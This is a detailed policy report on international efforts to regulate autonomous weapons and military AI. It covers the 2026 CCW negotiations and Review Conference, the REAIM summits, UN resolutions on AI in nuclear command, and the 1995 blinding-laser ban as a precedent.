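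Some provisions were dropped only near the end. Turkey was still explaining how it understood the paragraph on mission changes on the last afternoon, so that paragraph seems to have been cut in the final hours. The requirement of predictability was missing from the December draft, and some participants complained about this in January. It was back by June but gone again in September.

Human Rights Watch blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States" for insisting on the changes and calls the result "significantly watered down", but it considered the text a sufficient foundation for negotiations. The text still requires control and human judgement, restricts systems that cannot comply with IHL, and includes measures to reduce risks and ensure accountability. In den Bosch called it "a monumental result". That is generous, but if he had refused the deletions, he would very likely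 have had nothing to send to the Review Conference.

Governments also interpreted the agreement differently. Turkey joined the consensus but insisted that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument, while Austria wanted it to be one.

### From 42 supporters to 76

Support for negotiating on the text grew even as the text became weaker. Automated Decision Research counts 42 states behind Brazil's statement of September 2025 and 46 by the end of that year. Another 26 joined at the March 2026 session, some through a statement by the African Group, bringing the total to 72. Four more endorsed an updated Brazilian statement at the final session, making 76. Seventy of these were CCW parties, or 55 per cent of the membership.

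All of these governments had endorsed versions under discussion between May 2025 and 31 August 2026, before the last deletions, so the figure shows how many wanted to negotiate on the basis of the stronger text. Some of the 76 had never said that the result should be legally binding. Because CCW parties do not vote, 70 of them had no more power to open negotiations than 42, although they could make the objectors explain themselves.

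### Competing plans for the next mandate

The GGE's report recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the group should continue. The second recommendation left the whole dispute over a treaty to the conference. Thöni was to preside, and Elmer Schialer, Peru's ambassador in Geneva, was to chair the committee dealing with autonomous weapons.

Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Schialer circulated his own draft mandate on 23 October, which called for a "draft protocol" by 2028. Five days later, he and Thöni began closed consultations with the missions in Geneva. The First Committee added some outside pressure on 29 October by voting for Austria's latest resolution, which asked the CCW to move to negotiations.

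The main proposals differed in both speed and legal form:

| Proposed by | Work to be done | Legal form |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027 | Binding |
| Schialer, as committee chair | 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, and a draft protocol by 2028 | Binding |
| France | A "hybrid document" | Partly binding |
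| Germany | An "international instrument" | Not necessarily binding |
| United States | Five more years of talks on guidelines | Voluntary |
| Russia | Further discussions in the GGE | No new restrictions |

*'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises reporting by Politico and NPR on the positions of France, Germany and the United States. Britain had asked in September for a mandate that could "command broad support" and preserve the consensus on the text. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel were among the countries resisting binding rules. The resistance therefore extended beyond Russia and the United States, although those two could have stopped a treaty mandate on their own.

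Schialer's draft was closer to the seven states' plan than to the American one. It gave them a protocol but took a year longer than their plan, with five more days of meetings in total. Peru had wanted a sixth CCW protocol since 2021, so Russia and the United States may not have regarded the draft as neutral. But asking for more at the start gave the chairs something to concede.

### The Review Conference, 16 to 21 November 2026

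Russia objected to the agenda on the conference's first day. It also objected to the rules of procedure and kept out observers, including the European Union. A CCW conference has to confirm its rules by consensus before it can work formally, so a single government can delay everything else by disputing who may attend.

Russia had done this before. It refused to confirm the rules for the November 2024 annual meeting unless the other parties restricted observers' participation, so the parties met informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). A year later their annual meeting, under Uganda's Arthur Sewankambo Kafeero, used a shortened format with no general debate. It lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

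In November 2026 the objections forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, as Reuters reported in Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). This clearly disrupted the general review of how the convention and its protocols are working, which a Review Conference is also supposed to carry out. The talks on autonomous weapons continued informally. An informal meeting cannot adopt anything, but it needs no agreed rules, so Russia could not stop the others from drafting.

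Thöni and Schialer spent the week looking for a compromise between the treaty supporters and the objectors. Diplomats told Reuters that negotiators spent hours on "a handful of words" on the last night. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria, all members of the group of seven, softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing, as a Brazilian diplomat told Politico. The conference had been due to end on Friday 20 November but ended after four o'clock on Saturday morning.

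### What the parties decided

The GGE has a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons under IHL, and its report is due in 2028. The mandate does not mention a binding treaty, according to Stanciuc's summary of Politico's account. According to JURIST, the group will recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and the parties will decide only after the drafting is complete.

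The outcome keeps the two-year timetable Schialer proposed but drops his protocol. The United States did not get its five years or a commitment to voluntary guidelines, though either could still result. Russia had wanted the GGE to stay "a forum for discussions", but the group now has to produce a document. The seven states got neither the 2027 deadline nor the guarantee of a treaty they had proposed.

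The new mandate is to produce the instrument itself, whereas the old one was to produce only elements of one. In practice, this may be much like negotiating a treaty, since delegates will have to argue over complete provisions. But the instrument's legal form is as uncertain as it was in 2023, and a government that dislikes the draft in 2028 can still object, as it could have in 2026.

### A step forward or a failure

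The Swiss foreign ministry called the decision a significant step forward for humanitarian disarmament. According to Corriere del Ticino's *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026), the ministry stressed that all the main military powers had accepted the need for an instrument despite geopolitical tensions. It acknowledged that most states had wanted a binding mandate and that the main work was still to come. Thöni told reporters that diplomacy could "still deliver concrete results" in a divided world.

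The ICRC, which had asked for binding rules within a year, regretted that the conference had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, said the delay put civilians at risk. Before the conference, the campaign had called any mandate without a specified outcome "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject". By that standard the result was a failure, and the treaty supporters who accepted it had ignored the campaign's advice. One diplomat from a country that wanted new laws told Reuters the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

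Switzerland judged the decision by what the consensus rule allowed, while the campaigners judged it by how fast armies were adopting the weapons. By its own measure, Switzerland has a reasonable case, because the new mandate is stronger than that of 2023 and much stronger than the ten days of 2021. But it is hard to call the step significant before 2028, because the result could be a text with no legal force. That would give the objectors most of what they wanted, after two more years to develop the weapons.

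### What the presidency gained, and what it cost

Thöni's clearest achievement was to keep the drafting going while the formal conference was stuck. Russia's procedural objections could easily have used up the week, but his consultations with Schialer had started almost three weeks earlier, so delegations arrived with a draft mandate to amend. He also obtained a fixed reporting date.

It is less clear that he changed any government's mind. The reported last-minute concessions came from treaty supporters, and fear of an empty result explains them at least as well as persuasion does. When a president needs everyone to agree, the agreement tends to end up closer to the positions of the governments that are willing to leave without one. In den Bosch faced the same imbalance in September, when he responded to objections largely by removing the disputed paragraphs.

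The office came at an awkward time for Switzerland. The country had helped submit the paper calling for negotiations in November 2025 and was still asking for a binding instrument in September 2026. Two months later, its foreign ministry was defending a decision that did not contain one. In 2024, Thöni had proposed prohibiting systems that change their own mission without human validation, but the text he now had to guide through the conference did not even recommend limiting them.

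Switzerland was also absent from the group of seven. A president can hardly sponsor one of the proposals he has to reconcile, and the Netherlands likewise did not sponsor Austria's 2025 resolution while it chaired the GGE. But the presidency may not fully explain Switzerland's absence, because Norway, which had helped to submit the same paper in 2025, was not among the seven either. Switzerland's long legal work on the subject and its reputation for caution might have made it a useful ally, but the seven would still have faced the same objections from Russia and the United States.

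The drawback should be temporary, because Switzerland can argue for a binding protocol again when the GGE meets in 2027. But it has praised the open mandate in the 2026 decision as a significant step, which may make it harder to argue later that only a treaty is good enough.

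## Military AI beyond autonomous weapons: summits and UN resolutions

In most military uses of AI outside the GGE's remit, a person still makes the final decision. US forces used the Maven Smart System to help identify targets during the American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran in early 2026, as Klare reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026). Other software sorts intelligence, plans supplies or recommends courses of action to commanders.

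Suppose a program gives an officer 80 possible targets in an hour. The officer approves or rejects each one, so the program is not an autonomous weapon under the definition of September 2026. But with 45 seconds per target, the officer may be doing little more than trusting the software.

A ban on military AI systems other than autonomous weapons is hard to write because the same program might both schedule fuel deliveries and rank targets. Small and middle-sized states have mostly sought voluntary commitments on how armed forces develop, test and use these systems.

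### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea began the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) to extend the debate beyond autonomous weapons. The first took place in The Hague in February 2023 and produced a "Call to Action". RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) reports that more than 50 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed it. They committed to using military AI in line with their legal obligations and without undermining international security, according to IET's *Global summit calls for responsible use of AI in the military*.

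South Korea held the second summit in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024, with Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom as co-hosts. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* reports that 96 countries attended and 61 endorsed the outcome, a "Blueprint for Action". The United States endorsed it, but China did not. The hosts had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine, according to DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use*. The Blueprint was more specific than the Call to Action. For instance, it addressed the use of AI to spread weapons of mass destruction and included a pledge on human control of nuclear weapons.

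Spain hosted the third summit in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026, several months later than planned. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed its "Pathways to Action" at the summit, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45 countries, including Austria, the Netherlands and Switzerland but not Costa Rica, the United States or China. The document's 20 principles cover human responsibility, clear chains of command, risk assessment, testing and training. States also agreed to share information about national oversight "where consistent with national security", which lets each government decide how much to reveal.

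Singapore and Kenya helped extend the process beyond Europe and South Korea. They co-hosted the Seoul summit and organised regional consultations for Asian and African governments. Both sponsored the first General Assembly resolution on military AI in 2024 and endorsed the 2026 document. Neither joined the 42 states that called in September 2025 for negotiations on the GGE's text. In the GGE, Singapore had argued for a definition limited to weapons that identify, select and engage targets, partly to keep guided missiles out of the talks. REAIM may have suited such governments because they could help shape rules without committing to a treaty. In 2025, South Korea and Spain paid for another round of regional consultations, which Afina (2026) describes in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*.

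The 2023 summit set up an independent commission, whose report, *Responsible by Design*, made five main recommendations in September 2025. Three of them were a legally binding agreement to keep decisions on using nuclear weapons under human control, a permanent forum for dialogue, and a network of experts. RSIS found that governments left these three out of the Pathways document and kept only the other two, on legal and ethical principles and on national policies.

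### The American declaration of 2023

The United States used the Hague summit to promote its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which was similar in content to the REAIM documents. The version reproduced by the Lieber Institute under the same title calls for a responsible human chain of command and for measures to reduce accidents and unintended bias at every relevant stage of a system's life.

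The summits differed from the American declaration mainly in who ran the process. The Netherlands, South Korea and their co-hosts set the summits' agenda and prepared the outcome, whereas small states could endorse the declaration but did not draft it. By November 2023, 47 states had endorsed it, as Vergun reported in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (2023). They included the Netherlands, South Korea and Singapore, so REAIM's organisers evidently did not see the declaration as a rival. China was not among the endorsers, according to Wang in *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*.

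### The Dutch and South Korean resolutions

The Netherlands and South Korea brought the subject to the General Assembly in 2024. The UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024) lists 22 sponsors of the draft, including Austria, Switzerland and the United States. The Assembly adopted the resolution that December. It affirmed that international law applies throughout the life of military AI systems and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on military uses of AI other than autonomous weapons.

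Only 31 states replied, compared with 73 in a similar exercise on autonomous weapons a year earlier. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, suggest that governments have more developed positions on autonomous weapons than on other military uses of AI. Most states that replied wanted more dialogue, and many preferred rules based on how armed forces use AI rather than on the technology itself. The Secretary-General recommended a dedicated process open to all states.

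The second resolution took a small step in that direction by arranging three days of informal talks in Geneva. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and China was not listed among the opponents or abstainers. The American delegation, which had sponsored the 2024 draft, now objected to "creating a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control", as Klare reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025). The resolution contained nothing close to such a regime, but the delegation worried about where the talks might lead.

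The United States stayed away from the talks, held from 15 to 17 June 2026. Participants discussed options ranging from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to exclude AI from decisions to kill people. Russia strongly opposed anything binding. Participants agreed on little except the value of meeting again. The South Korean ambassador, Song Si-Jin, asked governments to prepare proposals for the Assembly's autumn session.

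### AI in nuclear command

Nuclear command systems detect possible attacks, inform leaders and pass orders to the forces. If software misidentifies a radar signal as a missile, a president may have only minutes to find the mistake. Even if a human decides whether to launch, that decision could be based on false information.

Mexico submitted a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems in 2025. fundsforNGOs' *Understanding the UN's Groundbreaking Resolution on AI in Nuclear Command Systems* (2025) lists Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta as the other countries leading it. None of the six has nuclear weapons, though other countries tested them in what are now Kazakhstan and Kiribati. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated.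 It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies ruling out systems that autonomously initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons.

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state supported it. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*.

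Several of these governments had already accepted much of the principle. In November 2024 China and the United States affirmed that humans should control "the decision to use nuclear weapons". The resolution also covers the rest of the command system, including the software that filters warnings, which might explain why neither country voted for it. This does not explain the French and British votes, because both countries had promised human involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions", which seems to include warnings.

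RSIS attributes the nuclear-armed states' opposition to their unwillingness to accept conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. The resolution's repeated references to eliminating nuclear weapons may also have put them off. France, the United Kingdom and the United States rejected the resolution, but they had earlier endorsed the voluntary Seoul Blueprint, which addressed the same subject with a pledge to "maintain human control and involvement" in nuclear weapons employment (quoted in GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*, 2024). The 2026 summit document omitted that pledge.

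### Austria and the Human Rights Council

Austria also works on military AI in the UN Human Rights Council, which Kmentt lists alongside the CCW and the General Assembly. In October 2022, the Council adopted a resolution on the human rights implications of new military technologies and asked its advisory committee to study them.

Human rights law matters because many military AI systems affect people before a war begins. An army might train a program to recognise suspects using phone records collected in peacetime, when most of IHL does not apply. At the June 2026 talks, Privacy International's *Statement for Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argued that human rights law already binds states from a system's development to its use, in peace and in war. If so, military AI is subject to binding law even where governments have agreed only to voluntary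 principles. But Opinio Juris' *Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism* (2026) observes that the official discussions still treated military AI as largely separate from wider debates on governing AI.

### Does the voluntary form attract the major powers?

Supporters of voluntary commitments expect them to attract governments that would refuse a treaty. The American and Chinese record in the table is a test of this expectation. The two UN resolutions are also not legally binding, though they are not pledges.

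| Text | Led by | Support | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, 2023 | Netherlands and South Korea | More than 50 states | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | United States | 47 states by November 2023 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Blueprint for Action, 2024 | South Korea and four co-hosts | 61 states | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Resolution on military AI, 2025 | Netherlands and South Korea | 167 votes to 5 | Against | On neither list |
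| Resolution on AI in nuclear command, 2025 | Mexico and five others | 118 votes to 9 | Against | Abstained |
| Pathways to Action, 2026 | Spain, as summit host | 45 states | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The Call to Action, the most modest of the summit texts, is the only one that both China and the United States endorsed. China stopped endorsing the texts once the commitments became more specific, and the United States stopped after a change of administration, although the commitments were still voluntary. Support from other countries fell too. In Seoul nearly two-thirds of the countries present endorsed the outcome, but in A Coruña only about 40 per cent signed on the day. RSIS attributes the drop partly to the summit's delay and to worsening US relations with China and Europe. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, describe the two leading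 AI powers as increasingly detached from REAIM, "at least for the moment".

The CCW has done better at keeping the major powers involved, even though many of its members want a treaty. The consensus rule probably reassures those powers more than a promise that a document will not be binding. At the November 2026 Review Conference, the United States argued for voluntary norms on autonomous weapons, nine months after declining to endorse the voluntary principles from A Coruña, which other countries had written.

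### What voluntary commitments offer, and what they may displace

Voluntary texts can also be faster to negotiate. REAIM produced three in three years, while the GGE needed nine to agree on elements of an instrument. The summits also brought in people who rarely speak at disarmament meetings, such as the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who joined a panel in Seoul. They know how an army tests software or trains its operators, which matters for systems that nobody expects to ban. Companies also attended, partly to promote their products, as the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs acknowledged.

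The speed is less impressive if armies do not change what they do. RSIS's *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (2025) argued that the Seoul document would achieve little unless governments committed resources to carrying it out. Endorsing it requires almost nothing of a government, and nobody checks whether governments keep their word.

Critics also fear that voluntary commitments displace binding rules. A government can cite its endorsement as proof that it is acting responsibly and that a treaty is unnecessary. Some contributors to the Secretary-General's report warned that initiatives outside the UN could fragment the debate and undermine more inclusive efforts.

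The endorsements give only limited support to this fear. Of the 42 states ready in 2025 to negotiate on the GGE's text, 22 also endorsed the Pathways document. Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Panama, four of the core group of seven that later pressed for a binding protocol, endorsed it too. These governments evidently did not treat voluntary principles as a replacement for a treaty. South Korea, Japan, Turkey and the United Kingdom fit the critics' argument better, since all four endorsed the principles and reportedly resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons. But they had military reasons to resist, and would probably have done so without REAIM.

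The risk may be greater for decision support and nuclear command, where no treaty talks are under way. Governments that want binding rules there would first have to agree on where to negotiate them. In *AI in the Military Domain*, Vestner and Cleobury (2026) see the June 2026 talks as a possible start for a single UN forum on military AI. They expect this to be difficult because many initiatives already exist and the great powers are reluctant to make rules together.

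## Blinding lasers, 1995: a ban agreed by consensus

The consensus rule has so far kept the CCW parties from agreeing to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, but under the same rule they banned another new weapon, blinding lasers, in 1995. The CCW Review Conference's *Final Document* (1996) records that they adopted the ban, Protocol IV, on 13 October at a conference in Vienna that 44 parties attended. Sweden had pursued a ban for years, and Switzerland had joined it in one attempt in 1986. Sweden stayed out of military alliances at the time by choice, as no treaty obliged it to be neutral. The United States had opposed any protocol on blinding lasers until six weeks before the parties adopted this one without a vote.

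### Why the weapon was hard to define

Armies began using lasers in the 1960s to measure the distance to a target, and later used them to guide bombs and missiles. The eye focuses visible and near-infrared light onto the retina, so even a low-energy beam can burn the retina in a fraction of a second. Binoculars gather more light and make the injury worse. According to *Blinding Laser Weapons* (Peters, 1996), the dangerous wavelengths run from about 400 to 1,400 nanometres, and the rangefinder on the American M1 tank works at 1,064. A ban on every laser that can blind would therefore have covered equipment that modern armies use every day.

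### From a failed resolution to a draft

Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973, according to *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995). In 1986, Sweden and Switzerland took a draft resolution to the International Conference of the Red Cross, which governments attend, suggesting that existing law might already prohibit the use of lasers to blind soldiers. In *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, the ICRC lawyer Doswald-Beck (1996) recalls that a few states with an interest in the weapons objected and most of the others thought they were science fiction. The conference only asked governments to take care when developing new weapons. Sweden raised the subject in the First Committee in 1986 and 1987 and met the same indifference.

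The ICRC then supplied the evidence that the two governments had lacked. Its staff searched military journals and found several articles describing lasers intended to blind. Between June 1989 and April 1991, it held four meetings with laser engineers, eye specialists, psychiatrists, military doctors and lawyers.

Much of their work dealt with the argument that it is better to be blinded than killed. Ordinary weapons such as rifles kill only about a quarter of the people they wound, so many soldiers blinded by a laser would otherwise have survived with a lesser injury. About half of wounded soldiers return to duty within fifty days, but blinded soldiers never do. Surgeons can't repair a burnt retina, and sight provides 80 to 90 per cent of a person's sensory information. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) added that an army would probably shoot at soldiers it had just blinded,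 so the laser would make killing easier.

Thirty-seven officials from 22 countries attended the last meeting in a personal capacity. They disagreed on whether the law already prohibited blinding lasers, but the great majority wanted a specific rule and thought a new CCW protocol was the best way to make one.

France requested a CCW review conference in 1993 because of the public outcry over landmines, and most governments wanted to discuss only landmines. Doswald-Beck credits "persistent and intensive pressure" from Sweden for a clause that let the preparatory group consider new protocols too. In August 1994 Sweden submitted a one-sentence draft that prohibited using laser beams against people with the intention or expected result of seriously damaging their eyesight. The ICRC submitted a broader text, which began "Blinding as a method of warfare is prohibited", but it failed because several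 governments would accept only a ban on blinding with lasers.

Switzerland supported a ban in the 1994 talks, but its own proposal that year concerned small-calibre bullets. Sweden took the main diplomatic lead after 1986. The Swedish diplomat Johan Molander chaired the preparatory group and later presided over the conference, so he could send a draft on lasers to Vienna even though no government had committed to the wording. By January 1995, 25 countries had spoken in favour of a protocol, and only the United States opposed having one at all.

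### The campaign of 1994 and 1995

Sweden could get lasers onto the agenda, but it needed help to make other governments care about them. In September 1994 the ICRC published an eight-page brochure with a photograph of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. National Red Cross societies lobbied their governments, and the World Medical Association and the American Blinded Veterans Association joined the appeal. In June 1995 the European Parliament and the Organization of African Unity endorsed a ban in resolutions that dealt mainly with landmines.

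Arms makers also helped the campaign unintentionally. In spring 1995 the Chinese company Norinco advertised a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair, stating in a leaflet that it could injure an enemy's eyes. The US Army was about to order the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), a laser mounted on an M-16 rifle that could burn a retina from 3,000 feet. Doswald-Beck writes that these two products ended the indifference of ministries that had thought such weapons were decades away, if they ever came.

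### Why the United States changed its position

American policy rested on a 1988 opinion by the Army's lawyers, who concluded that blinding an enemy soldier with a laser would not cause unnecessary suffering, the test that the law of war applies to weapons used against combatants. They repeated this conclusion in 1994 when they reviewed the LCMS. In February 1995 President Clinton told three members of Congress that negotiations on lasers might divert attention from landmines. Peters finds this unconvincing, because all three were prominent campaigners against landmines.

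Some American commanders already had doubts. When the military sent experimental lasers to Somalia in January 1995, the general in charge, Anthony Zinni, forbade his troops to dazzle people with them. Arkin reports that the Pentagon then reviewed its policy. In May, Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser weapon programmes, many previously unknown to the public. Doswald-Beck says this report, the press coverage and contacts with the ICRC prompted a high-level Pentagon study. On 31 July, 51 members of Congress urged Defense Secretary William Perry to prohibit deliberate blinding.

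On 31 August the Army signed a $16.8 million contract for the first 50 LCMS rifles and 25 training versions, out of about 2,500 it planned to buy. The next day Perry prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and announced support for an international ban. On 5 October, while delegates in Vienna were finishing the protocol, Perry's deputy cancelled the LCMS.

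Officials gave several reasons:

- **Little military need.** Perry had found few senior officers who thought blinding useful or appropriate. Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, said many people were uncomfortable with it and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements". A Pentagon spokesman called the LCMS of little real value and said its backpack was too heavy, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out*.
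- **Fear of proliferation.** The Marine Corps had warned that enemy lasers could stop its troops from using binoculars and rangefinders. An army that relies heavily on optics has more to lose than most if everyone has such weapons.
- **Protection for other lasers.** The State Department's explanation, printed in the U.S. Senate's *Protocols to the 1980 Conventional Weapons Convention* (1997), praised the protocol for clarifying that other battlefield lasers were legitimate.

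Together these reasons make the reversal look advantageous to the United States, which gave up a weapon of doubtful use and got legal cover for equipment it valued. But they do not explain the timing, since the LCMS weighed the same in October as in August. Pressure from Congress and the approach of the Vienna conference probably forced the Pentagon's civilian leaders to settle a question they had been leaving to the Army. How much of that pressure came from campaigners is harder to judge. Doswald-Beck worked for the ICRC, and Peters and Arkin were consultants to Human Rights Watch, so all three had reason to think the campaign mattered. The officials were explaining a decision in public and had reason to present it as their own.

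Human Rights Watch suspected that Perry's wording would let every existing American programme continue. The Army's lawyers had argued that a ban would not affect the LCMS, because its main purpose was to disrupt optical equipment. The LCMS was nevertheless cancelled five weeks later, though the lawyers' argument did not require it.

### A narrow text that nobody blocked

By then no other major power was blocking a ban. Russia had supported one in August 1994. China had expressed no opinion before the conference, but on 26 September it said it was ready to negotiate. It later criticised one German compromise as too weak.

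Wolfgang Hoffmann of Germany, who chaired the committee on lasers, set aside only four half-days for the subject. The United States proposed the phrase "specifically designed" from Perry's new policy. France took this to mean "exclusively" designed, which would have exempted any weapon with a second purpose. The Americans said one blinding function was enough for the ban to apply, and the ICRC persuaded delegates to write this into the protocol. Article 1 therefore covers weapons designed to blind "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions".

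A general ban on deliberate blinding caused more trouble. Britain and the United States feared that soldiers who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder would face war crimes charges. Germany replied that governments should worry more about the victims. Sweden rescued a general obligation by asking for another informal meeting with a few delegations late on 3 October. The delegates replaced the ban with a duty on states to take "all feasible precautions" against permanent blindness, a phrase that apparently came from the Dutch. They also created the protocol's main loophole by extending the exemption for incidental blinding to lasers "used against optical equipment".

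Austria had submitted a more ambitious draft and won one important addition, a ban on transfers. It argued that without this ban, a party to the protocol could supply the weapon to a state outside it. Several delegations were sceptical at first but agreed after asking their capitals for new instructions. Ten states also wanted to ban production, but four states objected that this would require verification, and the proposal failed. Austria's proposed clause on consultations about compliance also failed, mainly for lack of time.

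The result treats similar lasers quite differently:

| Example | Under Protocol IV |
|---|---|
| A laser rifle designed to blind people, even if it has other uses | Use and transfer prohibited, but not production or possession |
| A rangefinder that blinds someone by accident | Lawful, but the state must take feasible precautions |
| A laser that disables a camera or sensor | Lawful, with the same precautions |
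| A laser that dazzles people temporarily | Not prohibited, with the same precautions |
| A laser designed to blind people only through binoculars | Disputed |

In the last case, Arkin reads the protocol as protecting only the naked eye. Doswald-Beck answers that a laser blinds the person holding the binoculars and does not damage the binoculars themselves, so the injury cannot be called incidental. By that argument the exemption for incidental blinding would not apply, but the main prohibition still refers only to "unenhanced vision", which the protocol defines as the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses.

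Even the definition of blindness was a compromise. The protocol defines it as an irreversible and seriously disabling loss of sight, equivalent to being unable to see at 20 feet what most people see at 200. A laser specialist told delegates that this scale suited cataracts, not burnt retinas. A few delegations still wanted a figure to establish whether someone had broken the rule, and one said its weapons designers also needed one.

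These limits met the objections of the states that could have blocked the protocol. Armies kept their rangefinders, target designators and anti-sensor lasers, and governments did not have to admit inspectors. Fifteen states said publicly that the text was weaker than they wanted, but they accepted it.

### Compliance since 1995

The first dispute over the protocol's meaning began within three weeks. On 1 November 1995 an Army legal memorandum argued that the conference had made it illegal to blind soldiers on a large scale, but not to blind an individual soldier. Two members of Congress protested that this would make the protocol meaningless. In May 1996 Perry rejected the memorandum's reading. He acknowledged that the protocol allowed research and production, but said the Pentagon did not intend to spend money on weapons it could not use.

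Other early signs were good. The US Special Operations Command withdrew a prototype blinding laser, according to the Roanoke Times' *Laser Gun Blinds, Is Forbidden* (1995), and Doswald-Beck saw indications that Norinco had taken its product off the market. The protocol entered into force on 30 July 1998, as the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998) records. That week, Human Rights Watch asked in *HRW Questions US Laser Programs* (1998) how the United States would ensure that the dazzling lasers it was still developing did not blind people permanently.

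Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* (2015) presented the ban as a model for autonomous weapons, a comparison that Crootof (2015) disputes in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*. The Human Rights Watch report states that blinding lasers "have never been produced or used in armed conflict", which is too sweeping. Several companies had built prototypes, and British warships carried a dazzling laser in the early 1980s. According to Ratnasabapathy's *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (1995), the ICRC also believed that a laser had blinded an American soldier during the 1991 Gulf War.

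Those cases came before the ban, but the protocol provides for no inspections or reports that would reveal later ones. Governments have since accused each other of misusing lasers. In 2018 the Pentagon said that lasers from a Chinese base in Djibouti had slightly injured the eyes of two American airmen, and in 2023 the Philippine coast guard said that a Chinese ship had temporarily blinded some of its crew. China rejected both accounts. Even if the accusations were true, neither incident would clearly show a breach of the protocol, because neither took place in a war or involved a claim of permanent blindness.

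If armies have mostly not adopted blinding lasers, the ban is only one possible reason. By some estimates, the United States had spent more than $400 million on laser weapons by 1995 without fully fielding any. Laser weapons need a clear line of sight, smoke weakens the beam, and the person firing cannot easily tell whether it has hit anyone. The Pentagon cancelled the LCMS eight days before the protocol was adopted, so the protocol itself did not end it, although the Pentagon's spokesman linked the decision to the Vienna talks.

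The ban on transfers probably did more, because it outlawed exports just as a Chinese company was looking for buyers. The protocol also settled a legal question that general principles had left open. In 1988 the Army's lawyers could call blinding lawful because no treaty mentioned it. When they tried to preserve part of that position in 1995, members of Congress could cite a specific text against them, and the defense secretary agreed with Congress.

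## Landmines and cluster munitions: treaties made outside the blocked forum

The review conference that banned blinding lasers in October 1995 had met mainly to deal with landmines, but the parties could not agree on them. After further sessions, they adopted an amended protocol in Geneva on 3 May 1996 that still allowed armies to use anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or touches them. Nineteen months later, 122 states signed a treaty, negotiated outside the CCW, that banned these mines completely. Small and middle-sized states went outside the CCW again in 2007, this time to ban cluster munitions, which open in the air and scatter small bombs over a wide area.

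### From the 1996 protocol to Canada's invitation

The 1996 protocol required anti-personnel mines to contain enough metal for a detector to find, and mines laid outside fenced and guarded areas to destroy or deactivate themselves. Governments could put off the main requirements for nine years. Maslen and Herby (1998), in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, describe "widespread dismay" at the result. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), a coalition of non-governmental organisations, wanted a total ban, which is easier to check than rules about how mines are built and where they are laid.

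In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, hosted 50 states and 24 observers at a strategy conference in Ottawa. At the end he invited governments to return in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). A reluctant government could keep talking for years in the CCW, but Axworthy's deadline meant it would have to decide by December 1997 whether to sign.

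The United States also said it wanted a worldwide ban, but preferred to negotiate it in the Conference on Disarmament, a standing body in Geneva. *PDD 54*, a presidential directive, called that body "the most practical alternative". The Conference's members included Russia and China, which were unlikely to join the Canadian process. But it too worked by consensus, so either country could have stopped the talks.

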